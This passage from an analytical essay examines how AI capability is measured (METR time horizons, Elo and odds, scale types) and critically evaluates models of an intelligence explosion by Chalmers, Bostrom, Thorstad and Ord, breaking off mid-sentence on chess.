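In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but calls the graph's premise flawed because it uses human time to represent difficulty. METR's data list a time of 23 hours 37 minutes for one task, writing code to match payments across time zones and currencies. That figure reflects how people work, and a task that is slow for a person may not be hard for a machine. A computer can almost instantly multiply two 1,000-digit numbers, which takes a person days by hand.

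On METR's tasks, the time humans need tracks difficulty for AI systems reasonably well but unevenly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used item response theory to estimate how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems, and compared these estimates with the human times. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

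The human times are also uncertain. METR averages only the successful attempts, which can make hard tasks look short. If two people finish a task in four hours and eight others give up after six, METR records four hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by the same factor does not change their growth rate. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

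Human time can't measure the difficulty of tasks that no person can do. METR already uses experts' guesses for some tasks without reliable human times. For a theorem that nobody has proved, experts might guess ten years or a hundred, and no one could check. A system that succeeded at tasks no matter how long they take people would have an infinite horizon, but it could still fail at tasks that no person can do.

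Item response models can get around this because they can estimate a task's difficulty from machines' results alone. If weaker systems solve a problem in 5 percent of attempts and stronger ones in 40 percent, these models can place the problem on the difficulty scale even if no human has ever solved it. However, at least one system must sometimes succeed, and somebody must be able to recognise a correct answer.

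Capability can also be measured as improvement per dollar. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and human workers produce equal improvements. Below it, the AI is the better value. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed, and six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The task has no pass mark, so an AI could in principle beat every human record and keep improving. But the measure still requires an estimate of what people would achieve with the same money, and METR calls its estimate very uncertain.

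### An explosion without intelligence

Chalmers foresaw the objection that there may be no single thing called intelligence, and gave a version of his argument that doesn't need one. It uses two capacities, G and H. G amplifies itself, which means that systems with more of it can create systems with more still. Programming ability is a candidate. H is any capacity that people care about and that rises with G, such as the ability to do science. The argument runs:

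1. People can create a system with more G than they have themselves.
2. In the series of systems that follows, if one system has more G than another by some ratio, then the most G it can give a successor is higher by at least that ratio.
3. A high enough level of G brings any given level of H.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, G and H will both rise far above human levels.

Suppose people have a G of 1 and can create a system with a G of 1.1. That system has 1.1 times as much G as people, so it can create one with a G of at least 1.21. The 49th system in the series has a G above 100. Chalmers notes that the second premise doesn't have to hold forever. If a hundredfold gain is enough for superintelligence, the premise has to hold for only 49 generations.

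The second premise is the proportionality thesis with G in place of intelligence, so the worry about diminishing returns is just as strong. The premise also compares ratios, which isn't possible with every measure of capability. A success rate that starts at 50 percent can rise by a tenth of its value only seven times before the next rise would take it past 100 percent. An index with an arbitrary zero has no meaningful ratios. Time horizons do, since a four-hour task takes people twice as long as a two-hour one, but nobody has shown that a system with twice the horizon can build a successor with twice the horizon.

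The third premise can hold even if H rises much more slowly than G, and Chalmers adds that G need only correlate with the ability to create systems that have H. For example, better programmers may be no happier, but they might be better at creating happy systems. He regards whether these correlations hold as an open question, and warns that abilities that correlate in people may not correlate in machines.

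The evidence from AI research is mixed on this point. Between March and October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled from 23 to 46 percent, so progress in coding has carried over to at least some research. But the models that METR asked to design evaluations were also good at programming, and its staff could use nothing they produced. If building a better AI depends on judgment of that kind, then programming ability alone may not amplify itself for long, and G would have to include both programming ability and judgment.

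## How the choice of scale changes the growth rate

If a system's success rate rises from 50 to 75 percent, its successes increase by half, its failures fall by half, and its odds of success triple, from 1:1 to 3:1. All three describe the same improvement, so anyone stating how fast the system is growing needs to specify which measure they are using.

### Three types of scale

In the 1930s, a British committee debated for seven years whether sensations such as loudness can be measured, without reaching agreement. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement, each allowing different calculations. Apart from numbers that serve only as labels, like those on football shirts, he distinguished three types of scale, which differ in how far the numbers can be changed without losing information. In the table, x is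 the original number, r is any positive number and s is any number.

| Scale | Permitted changes | Example | Growth statements it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any change that keeps the order | hardness of minerals | "The new system ranks above the old one" |
| Interval | rx + s | temperature in Celsius | also "It gained twice as much this year as last year" |
| Ratio | rx | length | also "It doubled" and "It grew by 2 percent" |

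A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is a 100 percent increase, but the same rise in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 68 degrees, is a 36 percent increase. The percentages are meaningless because the zero on both scales is arbitrary. But if the temperature in Celsius rose twice as much in the morning as in the afternoon, it also did in Fahrenheit.

Narens and Luce (1986) proved that, under certain symmetry conditions, the only real-number scales that give more than a ranking are ratio scales, interval scales and one type in between.

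Stevens classed intelligence tests as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the Flynn effect and cultural development would lead to superintelligence even without AI. Chalmers answered that a gain of three IQ points a decade adds up to only 90 points in 300 years, far short of AI++. He may well be right, but he assumes that an IQ point is the same amount of intelligence at every level, which an ordinal scale doesn't guarantee.

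Chalmers's AI++ needs at least an interval scale, because its definition compares the gap between human and machine with the gap between mouse and human. If the mouse scores 1 and the human scores 10, a machine needs 19 to qualify. If we square all the scores, the ranking stays the same, but a machine with an original score of 14.2 now qualifies. If we take logarithms instead, the machine needs an original score of 100. A machine that originally scores 50 is AI++ on the first two scales but not on the third.

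Chalmers's requirement that each machine gain at least δ has the same problem. Suppose a series of machines scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and we replace each score x with x/(x + 1). The scores become 0.5, 0.67, 0.75, 0.8 and so on, and never reach 1. The machines meet Chalmers's requirement on the first scale but not on the second.

### A chess program on three scales

Chess players have ratings on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two ratings. If a player's rating is D points above an opponent's, then:

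Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as half. The odds are a player's expected score divided by the opponent's, which equals 10^(D/400) when the player is rated D points higher. Every additional 400 points therefore multiplies the odds by ten.

Suppose a program starts equal to an opponent that never changes, and gains 50 Elo points a year:

| Year | Elo lead | Odds | Expected score |
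|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 200 | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 400 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 600 | 32 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 800 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 0.999 |

The program's growth is linear in Elo and exponential in odds, which double about every 2.4 years. Growth in its expected score slows almost at once. The score rises by 0.26 in the first four years, 0.15 in the next four and 0.06 in the four after that, and it never passes 1.

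All three columns are correct. A player who earns a fixed prize per point should look at the expected score, because improvements after year 16 add almost nothing to the player's winnings against this opponent. Someone who wants to know how rarely the program fails should look at the odds.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord explains that a player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's "strength" in the Bradley-Terry model. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Papers that describe chess programs as improving only linearly could therefore equally describe them as improving exponentially, and Ord thinks it unclear which description is better.

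Ability in an item response model works the same way. With a steepness of 1, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on any task by about 2.7. A system that gains ability at a steady rate improves linearly on the index and exponentially in its odds of success.

### Turning a ceiling into infinity

A change of scale can also remove a ceiling. Hutter imagines a world that consists only of chess, where a perfect program has intelligence I = 1. The best program at time t has intelligence t, so it improves steadily until it is perfect at t = 1. On the scale 1/(1 − I), a program with I = 0.5 scores 2, one with 0.9 scores 10, and one with 0.999 scores 1,000. The best program's score goes to infinity as t approaches 1, so the same steady improvement becomes singular growth.

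Hutter distrusts the new scale because he finds the original more plausible. On the original scale, a program that gains 0.001 is only slightly more intelligent, and a perfect program is 1,000 times as intelligent as one at 0.001, not infinitely more. He is appealing to intuition and treating the original numbers as a ratio scale, which someone who preferred the new scale could dispute.

A better reason for distrust is that 1/(1 − I) becomes infinite when a chess program simply stops giving up points. If I is the program's expected score in a game, then 1/(1 − I) is the average number of games it plays for each point it gives up. This is a sensible quantity, and in the table above it always equals the odds plus one, so it reaches 11 after eight years and 101 after sixteen.

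The expected score of the program in the table approaches 1 but never reaches it. Hutter's program becomes perfect on a definite date, so its growth on the new scale has a singularity at that date.

### What survives a change of measure

Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever one grows without bound, the other does too. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, and so are Elo and odds. Odds and expected score are not similar, because expected score cannot exceed 1.

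Growth can be exponential on one measure but not on a similar one, as the chess program shows. Whether growth is accelerating can also depend on the measure, even when the measures are similar. Suppose a quantity equals t^10, where t is the time in years. It rises from 1 in year 1 to 1,024 in year 2 and 59,049 in year 3, so its growth is accelerating. Its logarithm to base 10 rises by 3.0 in the first interval and 1.8 in the second, so the logarithm's growth is slowing.

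Singular growth does survive. Suppose a measure equals 10/(10 − t), which becomes infinite at year 10:

| Year | Measure | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 2 |
| 9.99 | 1,000 | 3 |

The logarithm grows much more slowly, but each unit of increase takes a tenth as long as the one before, so it also passes every finite level before year 10. Taking the logarithm of a measure therefore does not change whether growth is singular.

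Claims of singular growth are the hardest to settle with data. Ord notes that whether growth is singular depends on its whole future course, so measurements over a limited period can neither confirm it nor rule it out without strong assumptions. Researchers can check whether a doubling time has stayed constant over five years, but the answer depends on the scale they choose.

### Perfect reliability and infinite time horizons

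Singular growth on one measure may be ordinary on another if the two are not similar. Ord borrows a distinction from physics between coordinate singularities and essential ones. When Karl Schwarzschild described a black hole mathematically in 1916, his equations had a singularity at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing escapes. Physicists took decades to establish that this was a coordinate singularity, meaning that it came from the choice of coordinates. The singularity at the centre of the black hole is essential, because no change of coordinates removes it.

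Ord's example for AI is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to measure reliability. Suppose a system fails on 5 percent of tasks, and its failure rate falls by one percentage point a year:

| Year | Tasks done correctly | Average tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 20 |
| 1 | 96% | 25 |
| 2 | 97% | 33 |
| 3 | 98% | 50 |
| 4 | 99% | 100 |
| 5 | 100% | infinite |

The last column grows by 25 percent in the first year, then by 33, 50 and 100 percent, and then becomes infinite. Someone who saw only this column might conclude that an intelligence explosion was under way. The middle column rises by one point a year until the system makes no mistakes. Many systems never reach 100 percent, but reaching it is not paradoxical.

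METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is somewhat like a mean time between failures. Suppose a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of human work that a task contains. If it avoids one in 90 percent of hours, its 50 percent horizon is 6.6 hours. At 99 percent, the horizon is 69 hours, and at 99.9 percent it is 693 hours. An increase of less than ten percentage points in the hourly success rate therefore lengthens the horizon about a hundredfold.

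The simple model helps to interpret the trend, although METR fits a different curve and real mistakes are not spread so evenly. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled every 4.7 months, which in this model means that the hourly chance of a fatal mistake roughly halved in the same time. If that continued forever, the chance would never reach zero and the horizon would always be finite. If the horizon instead followed a hyperbola to infinity, AI would become perfectly reliable on a particular date.

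Ord argues that even then, the model would be perfect only at the kinds of task in the benchmark. It might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another system might solve much harder problems of the same kind with far less computing power.

Unbounded growth in the horizon is therefore not evidence that intelligence is growing without bound. Growth in the horizon still matters, because a model that can work through a 600-hour project is far more useful than one that usually fails after a day, even if their hourly success rates are very similar.

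Ord raises the same worry about "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. On tasks whose answers a computer cannot check, performance might level off even with unlimited effective compute.

### Does exponential computing power bring only linear gains?

Thorstad bases one of his arguments against the intelligence explosion on a comparison of growth rates. Processing speed and memory have grown exponentially for decades, so intelligence would have too if it grew in proportion to them. Thorstad argues that it grows much more slowly. His main evidence comes from Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, who compared performance with computing power in five fields:

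| Field | Change with ten times the computing power | Data points |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | +242 Elo | 31 |
| Go | +246 Elo | 104 |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | error falls by 0.33°F | 22 |
| Predicting protein structures | +6.7 on a score from 0 to 100 | 5 |
| BP's search for offshore oil | success rate up 43 percentage points | 33 |

In every field, linear improvement required exponential growth in computing power. Thorstad takes this as a general pattern for tasks related to intelligence.

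Ord's point about Elo undermines the first two rows. Ten times the computing power gains a chess program 242 Elo points, which multiplies its odds of winning by four. According to Thompson and colleagues, chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2019. This growth is linear in Elo, but it means that their odds of beating a fixed opponent doubled every 3.2 years.

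Thorstad also says that if intelligence grows sublinearly with computing power (so that doubling the power less than doubles the intelligence), intelligence can grow exponentially only if computing power grows faster than exponentially. This is true if intelligence grows with the logarithm of computing power, but not for every sublinear relationship. If intelligence grew with the square root of computing power, quadrupling computing power every two years would double intelligence every two years. Similarly, the odds of winning at chess grow sublinearly, in proportion to computing power raised to an exponent of about 0.6, so they grow exponentially when computing power does.

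Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power of this kind, but they fitted it to the Elo rating itself and got 0.05. Stevens allowed logarithms only on ratio scales, so he would have objected to this calculation, which takes the logarithm of a rating with an arbitrary zero. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction about a game, but it would lower the power for a program rated 2,000 from about 0.05 to about 0.035.

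Much of Thorstad's argument still holds even if growth is exponential when measured in odds, because the choice of scale doesn't change how much computing power it takes to get from one program to another. On the chess figures, a program equal to its opponent needs about 45 times as much computing power to score 10 points out of 11, and about 2,000 times as much to score 100 out of 101.

The weather results also depend little on the choice of scale. Between 1972 and 2017, the average error of the US weather agency's three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 to 3.0 degrees Fahrenheit. At the average growth rate that Thompson and colleagues report, the agency's computing power rose about a hundred-million-fold over those years. Even if we measure accuracy as 1 divided by the error, it did not quite double. That measure would look explosive only if the error approached zero, which would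 be another coordinate singularity. If the trend continued, reaching that point would take about nine more tenfold increases in computing power.

The protein and oil results are weaker evidence. The protein result has only five data points. Neither measure can exceed 100 percent, so a success rate that rises by 43 percentage points with each tenfold increase can do so only twice.

Thorstad's other example is hardware. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent in fifty years, which he expects many readers to find implausible.

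The claim sounds absurd partly because it expresses growth as a ratio. The same growth is 25 doublings, and "25 steps more intelligent" sounds modest. If the computing power of a chess program had grown by the same factor, the results of Thompson and colleagues would predict a gain of about 1,800 Elo points, which would make its odds about 35,000 times as good. So Thorstad's example gives no reason to think progress has been small on every scale.

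But defenders of the intelligence explosion cannot just switch to a scale that shows slower growth, because they predict machines that are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and those predictions require a scale with meaningful ratios. Thorstad asks them to say what notion of intelligence makes such large increases meaningful, and then to explain why more of it would bring proportionally more ability to design intelligent systems. He also wrote that nobody had provided a plausible performance metric with consistent exponential growth. Chess odds and METR's time horizon arguably now qualify, but neither explains why design ability would grow in proportion, since a program whose chess odds have doubled is no better at designing chess programs.

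### Tying a scale to something outside the test

A scale is less arbitrary if its numbers correspond to something people care about apart from the test. In response to Chalmers, the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion on it would still matter a great deal.

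Capability can be measured in money. An average offshore oil well costs $650 million, according to Thompson and colleagues. A company whose success rate rose from 50 to 93 percent would drill 1.08 wells per success instead of 2, saving about $600 million for each successful well. Dollars have a true zero, so we can say that one improvement is worth twice as much as another. But prices also change for reasons unrelated to capability. The cost of the systems that played top-level chess peaked when IBM's Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov in 1996 and 1997, then fell while the programs kept improving. If computers become cheaper, a program's chess skill per dollar rises even though it plays no better.

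Time saved also has a true zero, but this doesn't fully settle the choice of scale. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours. One AI cuts it to one hour, and its successor cuts it to six minutes. The successor is ten times better when measured by speed, but the hours saved rise only from 9 to 9.9, and no later system can save more than ten.

Anyone can test a player's odds against an opponent by playing more games. The Bradley-Terry model also makes the testable prediction that if A has odds of 10:1 against B, and B has odds of 10:1 against C, then A should have odds of 100:1 against C. The model fails when A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, which can happen when each player's style suits it against one rival. Most intellectual work, such as proving a theorem, has no opponent, so these odds cannot measure it. Even in chess, they cannot measure endless progress, because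 perfect play exists and nobody can improve on it.

Research output is the most relevant quantity for an intelligence explosion, since the argument depends on machines that design better machines. Counting discoveries is unreliable because some are harder to make than others. Thorstad reports that new drug approvals in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He attributes the decline to good ideas becoming harder to find, but judging researchers by this ratio would make them seem forty times less capable.

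A better option is to measure how much sooner results arrive. Ord describes a case in which AI speeds up its own development tenfold, so each year brings a decade of the progress people would have made alone. This comparison works on every scale because it depends only on when a system of a given rank appears. If people alone would have built a system in 2040 and AI helps them build it in 2031, the system is nine years early whether we rate it in Elo, odds or anything else. But nobody can observe when people alone would have built it.

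## What grows in the arguments for an intelligence explosion

The right scale depends on the quantity being measured, and the arguments for an intelligence explosion don't all concern the same quantity. Good's argument is about which machines can design which other machines. Chalmers's is about intelligence and design ability, while several recent models are about how much research AI systems can do.

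### Better machines that never get far

In Good's argument, each machine designs a better one. Calling one machine better than another only requires ranking them, and each machine can rank above the last forever with little total improvement if the gains keep shrinking.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised this objection against Chalmers. Chalmers replied that his minimum gain, δ, rules out such a series by definition. This answers the mathematical point, but a definition can't guarantee that the machines exist. If the possible gains fall below δ, the series ends. Chalmers therefore needs a reason to expect gains of at least δ, and he offers the proportionality thesis as that reason.

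### The proportionality thesis

Under this thesis, a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Growth would stall if each 10 percent gain led to a next gain of only 5 percent, but Chalmers thinks a 10 percent gain would more likely produce breakthroughs that make the next gain much larger than 10 percent. He gives the example of Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, whose design ability he considers only relatively slightly greater than an average person's. In his view, that small difference led to the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance".

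Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so it can't show that the thesis holds through many rounds of self-improvement. He also objects that the example doesn't separate intelligence from design ability. He thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems.

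Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms of design ability alone. Thorstad replies that Turing's achievements would then be a reason to call the difference between him and an average person large. He adds that Turing's machines may have had no design ability at all. This last point is the most damaging because the thesis is about designers that create better designers, and the Turing example doesn't include even one round of this.

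The thesis could still be true, and Chalmers needs it only for a limited number of generations. He notes that a limited gain in intelligence would have some of the effects of an explosion if machines also became much faster.

### Can a machine outrank its designer?

Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, goes further than Thorstad and argues that, under certain assumptions, a machine can't design even one machine more intelligent than itself. He measures intelligence with ordinals, which are numbers for positions in a sequence that can continue past infinity. After 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on comes ω (omega), then ω + 1, and so on. Computer programs can represent many of these numbers:

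- A program that prints nothing represents 0.
- A program that prints only the program for 0 represents 1, a program that prints only the program for 1 represents 2, and so on.
- A program that prints all of these, one after another forever, represents ω.

In general, a program represents the smallest ordinal greater than all the ordinals whose programs it prints. Alexander imagines leaving an agent in an empty room for eternity to list the mathematical facts it knows. Its intelligence is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which it knows a program. The argument then runs:

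1. A designer knows its machine's code.
2. The designer also knows that the machine's mathematical beliefs are true.
3. The designer can therefore write a program that prints every ordinal program the machine would ever recognise.
4. That program represents an ordinal greater than all of those.
5. So the designer knows a larger ordinal than the machine does, and ranks above it.

Because a sequence of ordinals can't keep decreasing forever, Alexander concludes that a chain of machines in which each knows the next one's code and truthfulness must end, even if we reject his measure of intelligence.

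The assumptions are very strong, though. A developer may want a machine to believe only true mathematics without knowing that it does. The measure also doesn't account for time. A designer that would need a billion years to work out what its machine works out in a second still ranks above the machine, although the machine would be far more useful for research. And a chain that must end could still last a million generations. Alexander also gives an exception, in which a machine could outrank both of its designers if each wrote part of it and kept their code secret from the other.

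His ordinals do reveal a gap in Chalmers's argument. Machines at levels 1, 2, 3 and so on gain a full level at each step but never reach ω. Unless ordinary numbers can measure intelligence, a minimum gain at each step doesn't guarantee that a series of machines will pass every level.

### Bostrom's recalcitrance

Bostrom's model has separate terms for the effort that goes into improving a system and the difficulty of improving it. In Thorstad's summary:

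Rate of growth in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is design effort weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom assumes that a system's optimization power is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. To get hyperbolic growth, he assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so each unit becomes easier to add as the system improves.

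Thorstad's figures for this model, in which intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months, follow if intelligence had been doubling every 18 months through constant outside effort, and the system then adds its own effort, which equals the outside effort at the start. Setting I = 1 at that point gives:

dI/dt = c × (1 + I) × I, where c = 0.0385 per month

Inside the brackets, 1 is the outside effort and I is the system's own. The last I comes from dividing by a recalcitrance of 1/I. The solution reaches 2 after 7.5 months, 1,000 after 17.97 months and infinity at 18. The table compares this with two other assumptions about recalcitrance, with everything else the same at the start:

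| Recalcitrance | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| Rises in proportion to I | 15.4 months | about 2,150 years |

The times to double differ by only a few months, but the times to grow a thousandfold differ by centuries, so we can infer little about the rest of the process from a single early observation, such as the Turing example.

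Bostrom cites Moore's law, the regular doubling of hardware capacity, combined with advances in software, as evidence for falling recalcitrance. If capacity doubles every 18 months with constant effort, each unit must be getting easier to add. Thorstad answers that the effort wasn't constant. According to an economic study he cites, the research effort needed to double hardware capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He concludes that hardware recalcitrance has been rising.

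This is true of effort per doubling, but Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about 3-million-fold over those 43 years. A doubling at the end took 18 times the effort of one at the start but added about 3 million times as many transistors, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. Thorstad's objection to Bostrom therefore depends heavily on his separate claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware.

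### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. Between 1971 and 1991, spending on agricultural research in developed countries rose by over 60 percent, while growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15 percent. He argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty because it comes from the problems rather than the researchers. Even a small decline in research productivity would become large over many rounds of self-improvement.

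But growth can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, provided that the amount of research grows fast enough. Thorstad notes that many defenders of the intelligence explosion already include diminishing returns in their models. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains how this works, using an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = k × L^λ × A^(1−β)

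- A is the level of technology, and k is a constant.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- λ (lambda), at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast.
- β (beta), above 0, is how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

With a fixed number of human researchers, the percentage growth rate of A falls over time. But AI can turn better technology into more researchers. In a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues, which Ord describes, AI can do research as well as a person, and A is its computational efficiency. The amount of AI labour is then computing power times efficiency, or L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

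dA/dt = k × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays constant, the exponent 1 + λ − β decides the outcome. Above 1, efficiency becomes infinite in finite time. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and below 1 it is slower than exponential. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the previous one. Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

| λ | β | Exponent | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
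|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.81 years | 0.15 years | 4.7 years |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.23 years | 6.5 years | 30 years |

Ideas get harder to find in every row. In the top row, AI labour grows fast enough to outweigh this, and infinitely many doublings would fit within 5.3 years.

Thorstad's own figure for Moore's law also gives an exponent above 1. If λ is 1, an eighteenfold rise in effort during a 3-million-fold rise in transistors implies a β of about 0.19 and an exponent of about 1.8. So if AI did all the research on chips, and AI labour grew in proportion to the number of transistors, this model would predict hyperbolic growth despite the large fall in research productivity. The prediction would hold only as long as the old pattern continued and chip research needed nothing except labour.

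### Bottlenecks

Research does need other things, and Thorstad argues that one slow step can hold back the whole process. Suppose AI can speed up the steps that take nine-tenths of a process's time, but not the rest. Making those steps ten times faster makes the whole process 5.3 times faster, and making them a thousand times faster makes it 9.9 times faster. No speedup of those steps can make the whole process more than ten times faster. Better hardware, for example, requires mines, factories and power supplies, and Thorstad doubts that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

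This is a strong objection to endless acceleration but a weaker one to a large, temporary speed-up. The limit also holds only while nobody finds a way to speed up or avoid the slow step.

### More workers or better ones

In the efficiency model, doubling A lets the same computers do twice as much research. They can run twice as many AI researchers, or run each one twice as fast, but no researcher gains new abilities. If efficiency rises a thousandfold, a company that could run 10,000 AI researchers can run 10 million equally able ones. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion.

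Replacing intelligence with efficiency avoids the problem of measuring intelligence. Efficiency has a true zero, so "a thousandfold increase" has a clear meaning. But the model doesn't predict how intelligent the machines will become. Ord suggests treating the model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that helped more. He adds that there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion.

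### The time each cycle takes

The equations above also assume that every improvement takes effect at once, but developers have to finish a system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of one such round the "generation time".

Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per six months. If growth is continuous, A becomes infinite after six months. If each gain arrives only at the end of a six-month cycle, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after two and a half years. In this second case, A grows very fast but is finite on every date.

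Under Ord's rule, infinitely many steps must fit within a finite time, so singular growth requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. If no cycle can take less than a day, or even a second, singular growth is impossible, however large the gains per cycle.

The doubling time can be misleading here. In the example, it shrinks towards zero although every cycle takes six months. Similarly, a measure that grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next, 30 percent the month after and so on would grow faster than exponentially, but it would still be finite on every date.

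Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some improvements, such as changes to the software around a model, take seconds to make, but he expects these to run out quickly if nothing else changes. Better methods for the main stage of training a model take months to develop, and a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology could take decades.

He describes a plausible scenario in which growth speeds up, settles at a faster exponential rate and finally levels off. Suppose each cycle improves AI by 20 percent. The first cycle takes six months, and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. The first 17 cycles take 50 months and improve AI about 22-fold. Growth then continues at 20 percent a month, doubling every 3.8 months, until the room for improvement begins to run out. Without the minimum, infinitely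 many cycles would fit within 60 months.

### Knowledge that requires experiments

Experiments are one reason for a minimum generation time. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that discussions of an intelligence explosion often confuse intelligence with knowledge. He defines a system's accessible knowledge as what it can look up without running new experiments or gaining extra permissions. He calls one system more intelligent than another if, with the same accessible knowledge and computing budget, it proposes hypotheses that do better when tested. On this view, Archimedes was brilliant but couldn't have discovered relativity, because he lacked the mathematics and measurements it depended on.

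Luuk then models research as a search through hypotheses. With probability b, an agent picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share q of the hypotheses is productive, its chance of picking a productive one is:

b + (1 − b) × q

If half the hypotheses are productive, an agent with b = 0.9 finds productive ones 1.7 times as fast as a less intelligent agent with b = 0.1. If one in a hundred is productive, it finds them 8.3 times as fast. The ratio never exceeds 9, which is 0.9 divided by 0.1.

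In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always picked the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, and 9.4 when each test took one. He sees a dilemma for people who expect a fast explosion, because intelligence gives a large advantage only when most hypotheses are wrong, and even the best-chosen experiments take time.

The limit on the ratio depends on the values chosen for b. If the weaker agent always picked at random and one hypothesis in a thousand was productive, the agent with b = 0.9 would be about 900 times as fast. Nobody has measured b for human scientists, and it would probably fall as problems got harder. The minimum time per experiment is a better argument, though it assumes that greater intelligence can't find a quicker experiment or learn more from each one.

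Luuk accepts that tests can be very fast when they run entirely on computers. This exception is important because much AI research consists of writing and running software. But a test that requires training a large model still takes far longer than a test of a few lines of code.

### AI research by AI in 2026

AI systems already do some AI research. Ord's examples are finding better algorithms for training neural networks, designing a more efficient way to multiply matrices, writing code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. He calls these minor examples of partial automation.

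OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks between March and October 2026, to 46 percent. This figure measures the share of those tasks the agents can complete, not how fast research advances. Even if agents did 46 percent of all research work instantly, and people did the rest at the old pace, the work would finish only 1.9 times as fast.

METR's finding that Anthropic's models gained index points 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 is more direct evidence of acceleration, because it measures the models' progress. But it doesn't show how much of the speedup came from AI doing research and how much from more computing power or better ideas from people. A single increase in speed is also equally consistent with a permanent change to a faster steady rate and with growth that keeps accelerating.

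Automation still seems weak where research requires judgment. For example, METR's staff could not use the evaluations that models designed. That result covers the quality of only one kind of work, so it doesn't rule out large gains from automating programming and routine experiments.

None of these figures gives the exponent in the efficiency model or the generation time. Ord suggests governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training stage and later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Such reports would show whether AI is shortening the cycle or only increasing what each cycle achieves.

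## Limits that bind any reasoner

Some tasks have a best possible result that no reasoner can beat, however quickly AI systems improve one another. The headroom is the gap between human performance and that result. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that headroom can be small either because people already do the task almost perfectly or because the task is so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly.

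### Games

Tic-tac-toe is simple enough that a careful adult can always avoid losing, so even the most intelligent machine possible could only draw against that person.

Chess also has a perfect strategy. In principle, a computer could find it by working backwards:

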